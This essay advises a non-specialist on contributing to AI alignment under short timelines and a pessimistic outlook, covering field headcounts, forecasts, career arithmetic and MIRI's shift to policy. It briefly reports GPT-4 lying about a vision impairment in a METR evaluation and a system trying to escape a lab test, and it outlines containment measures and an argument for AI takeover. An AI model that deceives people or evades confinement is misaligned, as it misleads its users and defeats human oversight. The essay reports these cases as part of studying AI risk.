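# How a non-specialist can contribute to AI alignment when time is short and the outlook is poor

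## The question, the people it concerns and the field they would join

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. It is part of a wider field, AI safety, whose members also test AI systems for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, work on the laws and company rules that govern them, and run the field's organisations. The best-known work in the field is technical, and outsiders often assume they need technical training to contribute.

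Suppose a schoolteacher in her forties comes to think that AI may cause a catastrophe within a few years. She can't code, but she runs a department, writes clearly and has organised a conference or two. People usually enter a new profession by retraining for several years and starting near the bottom. If she is right about the timing, that may take too long. Suppose she also thinks that researchers probably won't solve alignment in the time left. Then work that gives them more time or changes what governments allow might be worth more than helping them do more research.

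### The terms

People in the field disagree about what "aligned" means. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists six published definitions and mostly avoids the word because of this disagreement. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 that an AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Evan Hubinger, another researcher, proposed in 2020 that an AI is "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. An AI that tries to do what a hospital wants but gets the drug orders wrong is intent aligned but not impact aligned. The plain definition of alignment, making systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, is closer to Christiano's.

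Under that definition, alignment doesn't guarantee safety. A system that helps its user design a pathogen is aligned with the user but dangerous to everyone else, which is one reason the wider field exists.

A non-specialist is someone without training in machine learning, whatever their other expertise. Experienced tax lawyers and school leavers are both non-specialists, though employers will treat them very differently.

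"Short timelines" is the field's phrase for the view that AI able to do most human intellectual work, or to automate AI research, is likely within roughly five years. Much of the writing on the subject refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, uses AGI to mean systems that rival people at nearly every kind of mental work, or at least at the kinds worth the most money.

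A pessimistic scenario is a future in which alignment is too hard to solve with the methods and time available, so that catastrophe is likely unless something else changes. A person can think alignment is hopeless even if they expect AGI late, and someone who expects it soon can think alignment is fairly easy. Most AI researchers don't consider catastrophe likely. Qureshi cites a survey of 2,778 of them in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something comparably bad, and between a third and a half put it at 10% or more. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, has called such worries "preposterous". So if our schoolteacher thinks the outlook is poor, she holds a minority view, but many of the people who build these systems think the danger is real.

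### What people in the field do

Alignment researchers study how to train and supervise AI systems. One problem is that people will eventually be unable to check the work of systems that know more than they do. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers hope the judge can tell which system is being truthful, even without being able to answer the question alone. Other researchers work on interpretability, which means examining a system's internal workings to understand how it makes decisions. Others assume that alignment may fail and try to limit the damage by confining a system to a closed environment or planting fake passwords that set off an alarm when the system accesses them.

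Evaluations test what an AI system can do and tends to do. 80,000 Hours describes one by METR, a testing organisation, in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, with the help of a human worker hired online. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied, falsely, that it had a vision impairment. A researcher carried out the browser actions for the model, so the test didn't show that GPT-4 could have managed alone, but GPT-4 generated the lie itself.

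People in governance work on the rules for AI. They draft safety policies for AI companies, argue over who should pay when a model causes harm, design protections for whistleblowers, and look for ways to regulate the chips that companies use to train models. Some want governments to pause the development of larger models.

Technical organisations also need support staff to hire people, run events, raise money and explain the organisation to outsiders. The writer Avital says in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety needs more than engineers* that "None of this requires linear algebra." Support work is the obvious place for a non-specialist to look, but governance has at least as much use for lawyers and political staff as for programmers.

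A handful of organisations come up again and again in the advice to newcomers:

- 80,000 Hours gives free career advice and runs a job board. It has ranked AI risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.
- BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety. With a team of seven it has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, according to 80,000 Hours.
- MATS runs a leading fellowship, meaning a funded programme of some months that trains and tests people before anyone hires them. Stanford students started it as a part-time project.
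- Kairos, founded in 2024, supports university groups and runs SPAR, a large research training programme.
- Constellation is an independent research centre in Berkeley, California, which hosts AI safety researchers and runs a fellowship called Astra.
- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work.
- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from 2000. It used to do mathematical research on alignment and now mostly argues in public for a halt to the development of superhuman AI.
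- ControlAI, founded in 2023, briefs lawmakers and campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful systems.
- PauseAI, also from 2023, is a volunteer movement that protests and lobbies for a pause in training such systems.

### How many people work on it

There is no census of the field, but the most detailed count, from 2025, puts it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in everything else. Its compiler listed 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones, mostly from web searches, and estimated the relevant staff of each. The same person's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. If both estimates are close to right, the non-technical side grew fivefold in three years while the technical side doubled.

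The count's individual entries are unreliable. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, though a member of the centre put the technical staff at about 18. It also lists 25 at a Cambridge centre where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. Qureshi thinks the total may be too low, because it leaves out anyone whose employer doesn't call itself an AI safety organisation. He estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AGI, but he gives no breakdown, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess. By either estimate the field is small, given that The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

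Few of these people work at the AI companies. Olson (2026) guesses in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. This is an opinion column, but the 2025 count also found few, with 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined.

For a non-specialist, the split between research and other work matters more than the total number of people in the field, and the sources seem to contradict each other on that split. In the 2025 count, nearly half the field is non-technical. But in April 2026, Kairos and Constellation described a field of a few thousand researchers and only a few hundred people in other roles.

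Most of the conflict arises because the sources group people differently. "Non-technical" in the 2025 count includes think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, many of whose staff are policy researchers. Kairos and Constellation were counting generalists, the field's word for people who run projects, teams or organisations instead of doing research. A policy analyst would therefore be non-technical in the 2025 count but a researcher in theirs. The 2025 count also classifies whole organisations, so all 20 people at MATS and all 18 at Constellation appear as technical, including operations staff. The share of people in the field who do no research of any kind is therefore probably well under half, though no one has measured it.

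According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 researchers and around 300 people for other roles in 2026. It would be a mistake to add these trainees to the number of staff.

### How the advice changed

When Avital first read about AI safety, she assumed that the field "only needed technical talent and money". She had neither to offer, so she went to graduate school for medieval history. One person's memory doesn't prove that advisers were telling people like her to stay away, but the impression was easy to form. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few dozen people worked full time on the risks from advanced AI in 2017, and a field that small has few posts for managers and press officers.

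By the time she wrote about it, she had met people who had left technical roles for communications, policy or operations because they thought that work was needed more. This is partly because of growth, since an organisation of forty people needs a finance manager that an organisation of four can do without.

80,000 Hours also shifted its focus towards AI. It had long advised people on many kinds of socially useful career, in line with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that the organisation's new effort would go towards helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It said that AGI might come soon, that there was still time to influence it before laws and norms were settled, and that staff couldn't cover AI properly while also covering everything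 else. 80,000 Hours would do little or no further research on careers unrelated to AI. It would keep its existing articles up and go on listing other work on its job board, but with stricter criteria.

80,000 Hours called the change a bet that might fail, and acknowledged that the causes it was dropping would get less attention. In January 2026 it changed the forecast in its announcement from AGI by 2030 to AGI within the next decade, and it now puts more probability on the years from 2030 to 2035 than on any earlier period. It bases its argument on a serious possibility of short timelines and doesn't claim that AGI is likely before 2030.

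The newer advice is much more welcoming to people who can't code. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, a primer for people considering a change of career, says that organisations working on AI risks have hundreds of jobs, most of them non-technical. In a 2026 review, 80,000 Hours calls field-building (work that increases the number, skill or coordination of people in AI safety) one of the most important paths available and says that applicants need no particular credentials.

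Kairos (2026) argued in April that generalists had replaced researchers as the field's biggest talent shortage. MATS, known for training researchers, has since added a track for founders and field-builders. Over the summer Kairos and Constellation ran the first Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the residents' work. Some were supporting university groups or working as chiefs of staff at new organisations, and two were running a three-day workshop for experienced professionals who want to move into the field.

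Both groups telling the schoolteacher this have an interest in recruiting generalists. Kairos trains them and has just raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to train more, so it can be expected to think the field needs them. 80,000 Hours exists to steer people into such jobs. Both may be right, and they are close enough to employers to know what they complain about. But employers can struggle to find people they want to hire even when many others are applying. Non-technical jobs can also require some technical knowledge. 80,000 Hours expects field-builders to understand the basics of the technical work. People disagree about how long that takes, and some of those interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks.

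### The options

80,000 Hours suggests that people who already have work experience start with 20 to 200 hours of reading about AI and talking to people in the field. At five hours a week, about what a teacher might manage in term time, that would take 4 to 40 weeks.

After that, her options vary widely in how much of her life they would take up. She could keep her job and donate to organisations that do the work, or to a fund that chooses among them. She could write to her representatives, join a campaign such as PauseAI's, or explain the risk to people who would listen to her but not to an engineer. She could help teach a course or start a local group, on the theory that bringing in several capable people does more than her own work would. She could also take on some research tasks, such as forecasting. Or she could leave teaching for a full-time job in operations, communications, policy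 or field-building, or as an assistant to someone whose time is scarce.

She may also decide to leave the problem to other people. 80,000 Hours has changed direction, but it still doesn't think that everyone who wants to do good with their career should work on AI.

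## How short timelines change what is worth doing

Our schoolteacher could spend a few months reading and then apply for jobs, or she could first take two years to learn policy work properly. The second plan is no use if the crisis comes in eighteen months. Forecasts of when it will come differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events.

### What the forecasters are dating

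The people who expect trouble soonest usually try to predict when AI will be able to do AI research. They worry about a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and so produces better AI. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on its podcast in May 2026 that a company with AI that can do this research could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on today's chips, and that five years of progress might then happen in one. He also reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic put a 60% chance on AI research being automated by the end of 2028.

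The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the group reported only slightly earlier dates. Brendan Halstead, forecasting with the group for the first time, put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

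In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their minds because METR, the testing organisation, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

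The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of the 2027 milestone somewhat below 50%, and worries that some readers now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Naam disagrees much more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI show it handling far shorter tasks than the forecasts imply, and that the gap grew between June and October. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't released the same detail. The most alarming and most reassuring evidence therefore come largely from different companies, so it's hard to say how far they conflict.

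Forecasts of more general abilities give later dates. In July, Metaculus, a public forecasting site, listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a more demanding event, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median year was 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. Both sets of forecasts predate the November news. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, told Wiblin (2026) in July that his median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and had doubled the pace of science. He picked that event because he regards it as the deadline for solving alignment. He also said he couldn't rule out it arriving within nine months.

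Recent forecasting results give some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the last 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. But 18 months is a short test, and being right about next year's systems doesn't guarantee being right about when AI will replace researchers.

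Someone choosing a career needs to know when her help will stop mattering, and none of these events marks that date exactly. In another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd said that people should plan around the years in which they could do the most good, probably those just before and after AGI. The primer from 80,000 Hours puts that period at 4 to 15 years from now, because it assumes that unusually good opportunities will continue for 1 to 10 years after AGI arrives. Anyone who expects a takeover would find that assumption optimistic. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a deliberate slowdown would give her more time.

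### Why a graduate and an official should plan differently

Todd plans around three scenarios. In the first, the people at the leading AI companies are right, AI automates AI research within a couple of years, and something like AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, they are too optimistic: the supply of chips grows more slowly, AI doesn't automate AI research until the early 2030s, and very powerful AI arrives by the end of that decade. In the third, current methods stop yielding gains or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls, possibly for decades. Todd told The Cognitive Revolution that the third scenario seems increasingly unlikely, though the cost of computing might still cause it.

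A student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029. Todd's rough guess is that someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential government post might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. The official has little to gain from more preparation, so they can concentrate on the first scenario. The student will often do better to plan for the second scenario and accept the risk of being too late.

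Todd explains this with two curves. A person's ability to help rises with experience, while the value of a given amount of help falls as more people join in, and he says the best year to aim for is where the curves cross. But the crossing point depends on the units used to draw the curves. A better rule is to keep preparing as long as your ability grows by a larger percentage each year than the value of help falls. If a year's training makes a student 40% more useful while help loses 15% of its value, she should keep training, provided she expects to have enough time left afterwards.

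80,000 Hours turns this into advice by age. People under 24 should mostly build skills, people over 30 should mostly use the ones they have, and those in between could do either. By that rule, our schoolteacher should start now. But age is only a stand-in for how much more useful she could become, which also depends on the work she chooses. If she wants to run a training programme, she can draw on her senior experience in a school, and a hundred hours of reading may be enough before she starts using her skills, like the official. If she wants to draft legislation at a policy institute, she would be a beginner and would need to build skills first, like the student.

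### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that dangerously capable AI arrives in 2, 8 or 20 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that a non-specialist's work counts only if she does it before then. On path A she starts useful work after six months. On path B she trains for two years and is then 1.5 times as productive. One unit of output is a year of work at path A's rate.

| Arrival | Probability | Path A | Path B |
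|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 8 years | 0.4 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 20 years | 0.3 | 19.5 | 27 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 9.3 | 11.7 |

Path B is better overall, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the 20-year scenario. If she knew the arrival date, she would choose Path A for anything within five years and Path B for anything later.

Suppose a year's work does more good in the two-year scenario than in the others. Path A gets 0.45 of its 9.3 from that scenario and 8.85 from the others, while B gets all of its 11.7 from the others. So A is better if a year in the two-year scenario counts for more than (11.7 − 8.85) ÷ 0.45, or about 6.3 times as much as a year elsewhere. This weight is separate from the scenario's probability, which is already in the sum. People who say "short timelines matter more" sometimes count the same consideration twice, by raising the probability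 because the scenario is frightening and then weighting it again.

The answer is sensitive to assumptions that she can partly check.

| Change to the example | Path A | Path B | Weight A needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Nothing after year ten counts | 6.3 | 7.2 | 3 |
| On path A she learns on the job and is 1.25 times as productive from year two | 11.3 | 11.7 | 2 |
| Training makes her only 1.2 times as productive | 9.3 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
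| She takes 18 months to start on path A | 8.3 | 11.7 | 24 |
| Work stays useful for two years after arrival | 11.3 | 14.7 | 24 |

The length of the job search matters more than most people would guess. Someone who spends a year and a half on applications has lost most of the time she would have if timelines are short, and with it most of the advantage of choosing to act at once. But a job is often good training too, so the comparison shouldn't assume that she learns nothing on path A. She should ask people who hire for the work how much difference the two years of training would make.

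Todd's own figures show how easily such calculations mislead. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a year's training that made someone 20% more productive would make up for the time it took in roughly four or five years, and so was worth doing even with only five years to plan for. That isn't quite right if the person does nothing useful while training. She would produce 4.8 years' worth of work in the five years, against 5 without the training, and would break even after six. With the 30% gain assumed in the 80,000 Hours primer, she would break even after about four years and four months.

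### How much extra weight the short scenario deserves

A factor of six sounds extravagant, but there is a decent argument for something like it. If AI arrives in two years, few people will have prepared, so each extra person matters more. The headcounts for 2022 and 2025 imply that the field grew 2.75 times in three years. At that pace the field would be more than seven times its 2025 size by 2031. If the value of one more person falls in proportion to the number already there, neglect alone could supply most of the factor. (The growth may not last, and that rule about value is a rough one.)

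Work aimed at the near future is also easier to direct. Unlike someone planning for 2040, someone planning for 2028 knows roughly which companies will lead, who will be in government and what the systems will look like. Ord, who thinks AI will probably take longer, told Wiblin that he accepts these advantages. Expecting AI too early may also be easier to recover from than expecting it too late. A person who prepares for 2028 and is wrong can usually turn to slower work afterwards, whereas someone who is halfway through a doctorate when AI arrives in 2028 has little to offer.

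But people can change less in two years. Passing a law, founding a field or building a large organisation usually takes longer. thezvi has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company builds it in 2027. If he's right, much of the work done in that scenario achieves little, and a year of it might deserve less weight than a year of work in other scenarios. The main exception is work that might delay superintelligence.

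The example may also overstate how much a newcomer can contribute, because it counts path A as fully productive from the seventh month. If she works at half speed for her first year on the job, and arrival is two years away, she completes the equivalent of one year's work before then instead of one and a half. An experienced official can use both years fully, so the two-year scenario deserves more of his attention than of hers.

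Ord's other objection is that if everyone works only on projects that pay off within a year or two, and AI takes ten to arrive, nobody will have spent the decade building the institutions and treaties that the extra time allowed. He wants some people to specialise in preparing for early arrival and others in preparing for late arrival. For an individual, this means considering what others are already doing as well as the forecasts. Someone unusually well placed to do slow work shouldn't drop it just because most of her friends expect AI in 2027.

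A weight of two or three seems defensible for a newcomer. Six is hard to justify unless she has found a specific piece of work that she can start quickly and that would matter in the next two years. With a weight of three, path B is still ahead in the original example, but path A is ahead if she would also learn a good deal on the job. The second case is probably more realistic for someone with twenty years of experience to build on.

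### Act now, train first or stay put

She can easily test the advice to act at once. Todd says that people have made dramatic career changes within months, although many of the jobs are very competitive. A round of applications would take her some evenings, and she would learn more about path A from the results than from another month of reading forecasts. She shouldn't resign first, because she could spend her savings expecting the world to look completely different in three years and then find that it doesn't.

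Training makes more sense once she knows what she lacks. 80,000 Hours advises experienced people who don't get a job to identify and get the minimum extra skills, contacts or credentials they need. It also suggests that two years of excelling at something are worth more than four years of mediocre work on AI. Both points favour training in something other employers also want, such as running an organisation or working in government, because it keeps its value if advanced AI takes twenty years to arrive. If she can't name the job her course is meant to lead to, or keeps pushing back the date she would start that job, she is probably using the course to put off a decision.

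She could also stay in her present job and help part-time. If she starts tomorrow and achieves a tenth of what a full-time worker would, the same arithmetic gives her an expected total of 0.98 years, about a tenth of path A's. If she had to choose between this and path A, she should stay in her job only if her chance of being hired was below about one in ten. But she can work evenings while she applies for jobs or trains, and in the two-year scenario that work gives 0.2 years, while path B gives nothing.

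A journalist, a civil servant in a technology ministry or a union official may already have an audience or influence that would take years to rebuild elsewhere. For people who stay in their jobs, Todd suggests donating, correcting misconceptions and building political support for a pause. Donating involves almost no lead time for the donor, though the organisation still has to spend the money. Bringing other people into the field is slower than it looks, because the recruits' lead time is added to the recruiter's.

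80,000 Hours recommends trying whichever path she chooses for 3 to 12 months and then reconsidering. AI Futures moved its forecast dates by about a year and a half in one quarter, so a plan that makes sense only on this month's forecast won't last long. thezvi considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it collapses when nothing decisive happens by then. Hardly any single job avoids both problems, but one she can start soon, with skills she could use elsewhere, comes fairly close.

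### If AI will soon do the work she trains for

Path B is risky even if catastrophe is a long way off, because AI may learn to do policy analysis or event planning before she does, or shortly afterwards. Todd told 80,000 Hours that such changes can look slow and then happen suddenly. If AI can do 0.5% of a job this year and the share grows eightfold annually, it will be able to do 4% next year, 32% the year after and nearly all of it the year after that.

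He thinks training can still be worthwhile, because automating part of a job often makes the rest more valuable. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and their employment has risen even as AI has become good at it. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and teller employment rose for another 20 years. It fell once customers could bank online. If AI safety work follows the same pattern, someone who can direct AI systems well might achieve much more in their last few years of work than in all the earlier ones.

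This is less comforting for beginners, because Todd also expects many organisations to need fewer junior staff and perhaps more managers to oversee AI agents. A person who trains for two years may find that the entry-level job is gone, or that her training no longer gives her an edge once everyone has a good AI assistant. If, in the example, her advantage on path B disappears after year four and she then works at path A's rate, her expected total on path B falls from 11.7 to 8.5, and path A comes out ahead even without extra weight on the short scenario. The objection is therefore strong against training in tasks that AI is likely to take over, but much weaker against gaining experience that AI can't easily copy.

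Qureshi lists the kinds of experience Todd suggests, including social skills, messy real-world judgement and work that makes AI systems more useful, such as reviewing what they produce. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligent system to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. It might need between six months and 20 years, depending on the occupation, to perform at a senior level, because some knowledge comes only from being there while things happen. That estimate is speculative, and the time could be shorter if many copies of a system pool what they learn. In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd recommends continually moving to whatever AI can't yet do. For our schoolteacher, two years learning to summarise regulations would be a poor bet. A year in a legislator's office would be a better one, because she and the staff would get to know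 each other.

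## How a pessimistic view of alignment changes what is worth doing

Our schoolteacher could choose a path that fits the timelines and still achieve nothing if nobody can solve alignment in the time left. Some people who believe this have given up on research and are trying to stop anyone from building very capable systems.

### Soon and hard are separate beliefs

Different evidence bears on how soon AGI will arrive and on whether alignment will fail. A new model that writes better software might be a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it is weak evidence about whether the model will stay honest when nobody can check its work.

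MIRI is pessimistic mainly because it thinks alignment is difficult. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote in a 2023 statement for a US Senate forum that MIRI still hoped alignment was solvable in principle, but that it might take several generations of research. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers that autumn, the median estimate for AGI was nine years away, and one researcher's estimate was 52 years. Even 52 years may be too short if the research takes generations.

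If AI comes soon and alignment is fairly easy, the urgent job is to get companies to use the methods that work and to keep powerful systems away from people who would misuse them. If alignment is hard but AI is thirty years off, there is time to train researchers and build institutions. Someone who believes AI is coming soon and alignment is hard has to ask whether researchers can finish their work in time.

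### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) treats the difficulty of making advanced AI safe as a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divides that spectrum into three scenarios.

- **Optimistic.** Existing methods, such as training a system on people's ratings of its answers, are already largely sufficient. The main dangers are misuse, the effects of automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic would help to put AI to good use and might turn to advising policymakers.
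- **Intermediate.** Catastrophe is plausible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them to others.
- **Pessimistic.** People simply can't control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety methods fail and "sound the alarm" so that governments and other institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

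Anthropic also mentions a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might halt AI progress and focus on safety research in the meantime. MIRI's stated position is close to this. A halt would have to be permanent if alignment is impossible, but if alignment is only slow, the halt has to last long enough to solve it, and somebody has to keep doing the research.

The worst scenario for alignment may look like the best one until someone builds a very powerful system, so a schoolteacher who finds her chatbot polite and helpful doesn't have good evidence against a pessimistic scenario. Anthropic concludes that people should act as if they may be in one until they have such evidence.

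Anthropic concentrates on the intermediate scenario, where it thinks research is most likely to change the outcome. It also sells AI systems. In his notes on the essay, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak complained that it never discusses the incentives that push the company's founders, funders and staff to go faster. Some employees share the worry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Jacob Coxon had left, saying the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. One resignation doesn't settle which scenario is right. But an AI company would have a lot to lose by announcing that alignment had failed, and anyone waiting for such an announcement should take that into account.

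### Dying with dignity, or playing to win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published the best-known statement of pessimism on 1 April 2022. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment and suggested that people aim to help it "die with dignity". He presented this as MIRI's new strategy. That part was probably an April Fool's joke, but Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, had heard him make nearly all the same points at other times.

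Yudkowsky was partly addressing how hard it is to keep working when nothing you do makes survival likely. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three ways to deal with this: change your psychology, change your beliefs or change your goal. Yudkowsky changed the goal. He proposed that people try to raise the log-odds of survival, so that every doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of progress. He called that progress "dignity", so despite the phrase "death with dignity", he wasn't telling anyone to accept death.

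Yudkowsky also warned against planning only for convenient worlds. Someone whose scheme depends on an unlikely assumption may reason that if the assumption is false everyone is dead anyway, so she may as well act as if it's true. He objected that people rarely do this just once. They meet another unpleasant fact, assume that away too, and soon they are planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. A plan that depends on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, has a 0.8% chance of applying to the real world. He added that desperate schemes usually do harm, because their inventors dismiss objections by saying that we're all doomed otherwise. He would rather people prepare for the world they think they live in, so that they can use good luck if it comes.

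In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the strategy but dislikes the mood. The phrase "die with dignity" made him think of terminally ill patients, and he found it depressing. He prefers an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win her the game (her "outs") and play so that she wins if she draws one. She shouldn't try to limit her losses, because she will lose anyway.

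Ladish admits that this approach could encourage people to plan for convenient worlds. He answers that an out has to be real, and that people who can't find one should spend their time looking. He also thinks that any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it's legitimate to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. For example, a treaty to halt AI development would need a way to check that countries were complying, and someone can work on that without assuming that governments will sign. Ladish rejects crazy or violent plans because most of them are unlikely to work, even in a desperate situation.

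The choice of metaphor is a matter of temperament. Ladish's distinction is more useful because our schoolteacher can apply it to her plans. She can ask whether most ways of avoiding catastrophe would need her work, or whether it helps only if her favourite guess is right.

### What doubling the odds is worth

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 1% chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99, and doubling them gives 2 to 99, which is a chance of 2 in 101, or just under 2%. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and doubling them gives 2 to 1, or a chance of about 67%.

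On Yudkowsky's log-odds scale these are equal achievements, but the first adds one percentage point to the chance of survival and the second adds nearly 17. If the chance is p, doubling the odds adds p(1 − p) ÷ (1 + p). This gain is largest when p is about 41% and approaches zero as p nears 0% or 100%. Log-odds are therefore a poor way to compare the value of work in worlds with different chances of survival, though they are a good way to track progress.

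A low chance of survival isn't a reason to give up. With more than eight billion people alive, raising that chance by one percentage point would save about 80 million lives on average. Small gains also add up, since doubling the odds seven times would turn a 1% chance into 56%.

The argument that "even 1% matters" doesn't show that a particular pessimist should work on alignment. A schoolteacher won't double humanity's odds, and the argument doesn't establish whether her work would change them at all, or in which direction. If she can't name a way it might improve them, she could reasonably decide to do good elsewhere.

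Most pessimists are unsure how bad things are. Someone might be 80% confident that the chance of survival is 1%, but think there is a 20% probability that it is 50%. Work that doubled the odds of survival in both cases would add 4.1 percentage points on average, and 3.3 of those would come from the hopeful case. This supports Anthropic's focus on the middle of the range, even for someone more pessimistic than Anthropic. She avoids the mistake Yudkowsky warned about as long as she keeps counting the hopeful case at 20% rather than treating it as a fact.

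### Why some pessimists turned to politics

If alignment needs more time than researchers have, extra research is unlikely to save anyone unless they also get more time. Companies in a race can't be relied on to provide it, so governments would have to slow or stop them. Persuading governments takes lawyers, diplomats, writers and organisers, so on this argument a non-specialist may have more to offer than many engineers.

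MIRI followed roughly this path. According to its own history, it began with the aim of speeding up smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but he changed his mind, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. It spent most of the next two decades on research and on building a community of people who cared about the problem. In December 2020 Nate Soares, another of its leaders, wrote that the research programme MIRI started in 2017 had largely failed.

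After two years of looking for better plans, MIRI shifted in 2023 towards policy and communications because its hopes of a technical solution in time had fallen further, while its hopes for politics had risen. Officials and the public had reacted more sensibly to warnings about extinction than it had expected, and an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs had been *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

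Soares and Yudkowsky made the full case for pessimism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Soares gave the basic argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Engineers grow a modern AI system through training rather than designing its behaviour piece by piece, and the result does things that nobody asked for. Today this may be merely odd, as when a system tries and fails to escape in a laboratory test. If companies keep growing more capable systems by the same methods, they will eventually have something much smarter than people, with drives that nobody chose. It will rearrange the world to suit those drives, and Soares and Yudkowsky expect this to kill everyone.

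They think this would happen whoever built the system, so it wouldn't help for a careful company or a friendly country to build it first, and a halt that left anyone out would fail too. So MIRI (2025) published a draft international agreement alongside its work on the book. By then its two main teams worked on communications and governance, and it did little alignment research. It was looking for people with policy experience and writers who could explain technical ideas. It still needed technical researchers to work out how to monitor the chips that companies use for training.

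MIRI also has a less demanding goal than an immediate halt. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours building an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology that governments would need to restrict dangerous AI development internationally. Governments could build it now and decide later whether to use it.

### When pessimism favours politics, and when it doesn't

Pessimism about alignment isn't enough reason to work on a halt, because a halt may be even less likely than a technical solution. The figures below are invented. Each row shows what one person believes and how many percentage points the chance of survival would rise if someone doubled the odds of research succeeding or the odds of a halt.

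| Belief | Research succeeds without a halt | A halt happens | Survival if it happens | Gain from research | Gain from politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is very hard, a halt is possible | 2% | 10% | 60% | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Alignment is very hard, a halt is nearly impossible | 2% | 0.5% | 60% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Alignment is tractable | 50% | 5% | 90% | 15.8 | 1.8 |

The first two people are equally pessimistic about research, but only the first should prefer politics, because they have different opinions of governments. The table leaves out the benefit of better research during a halt. It also treats both doublings as equally easy, which they aren't for a non-specialist. If our schoolteacher would be seven times as effective at political work as at supporting research, she could choose politics even if she held the second set of beliefs.

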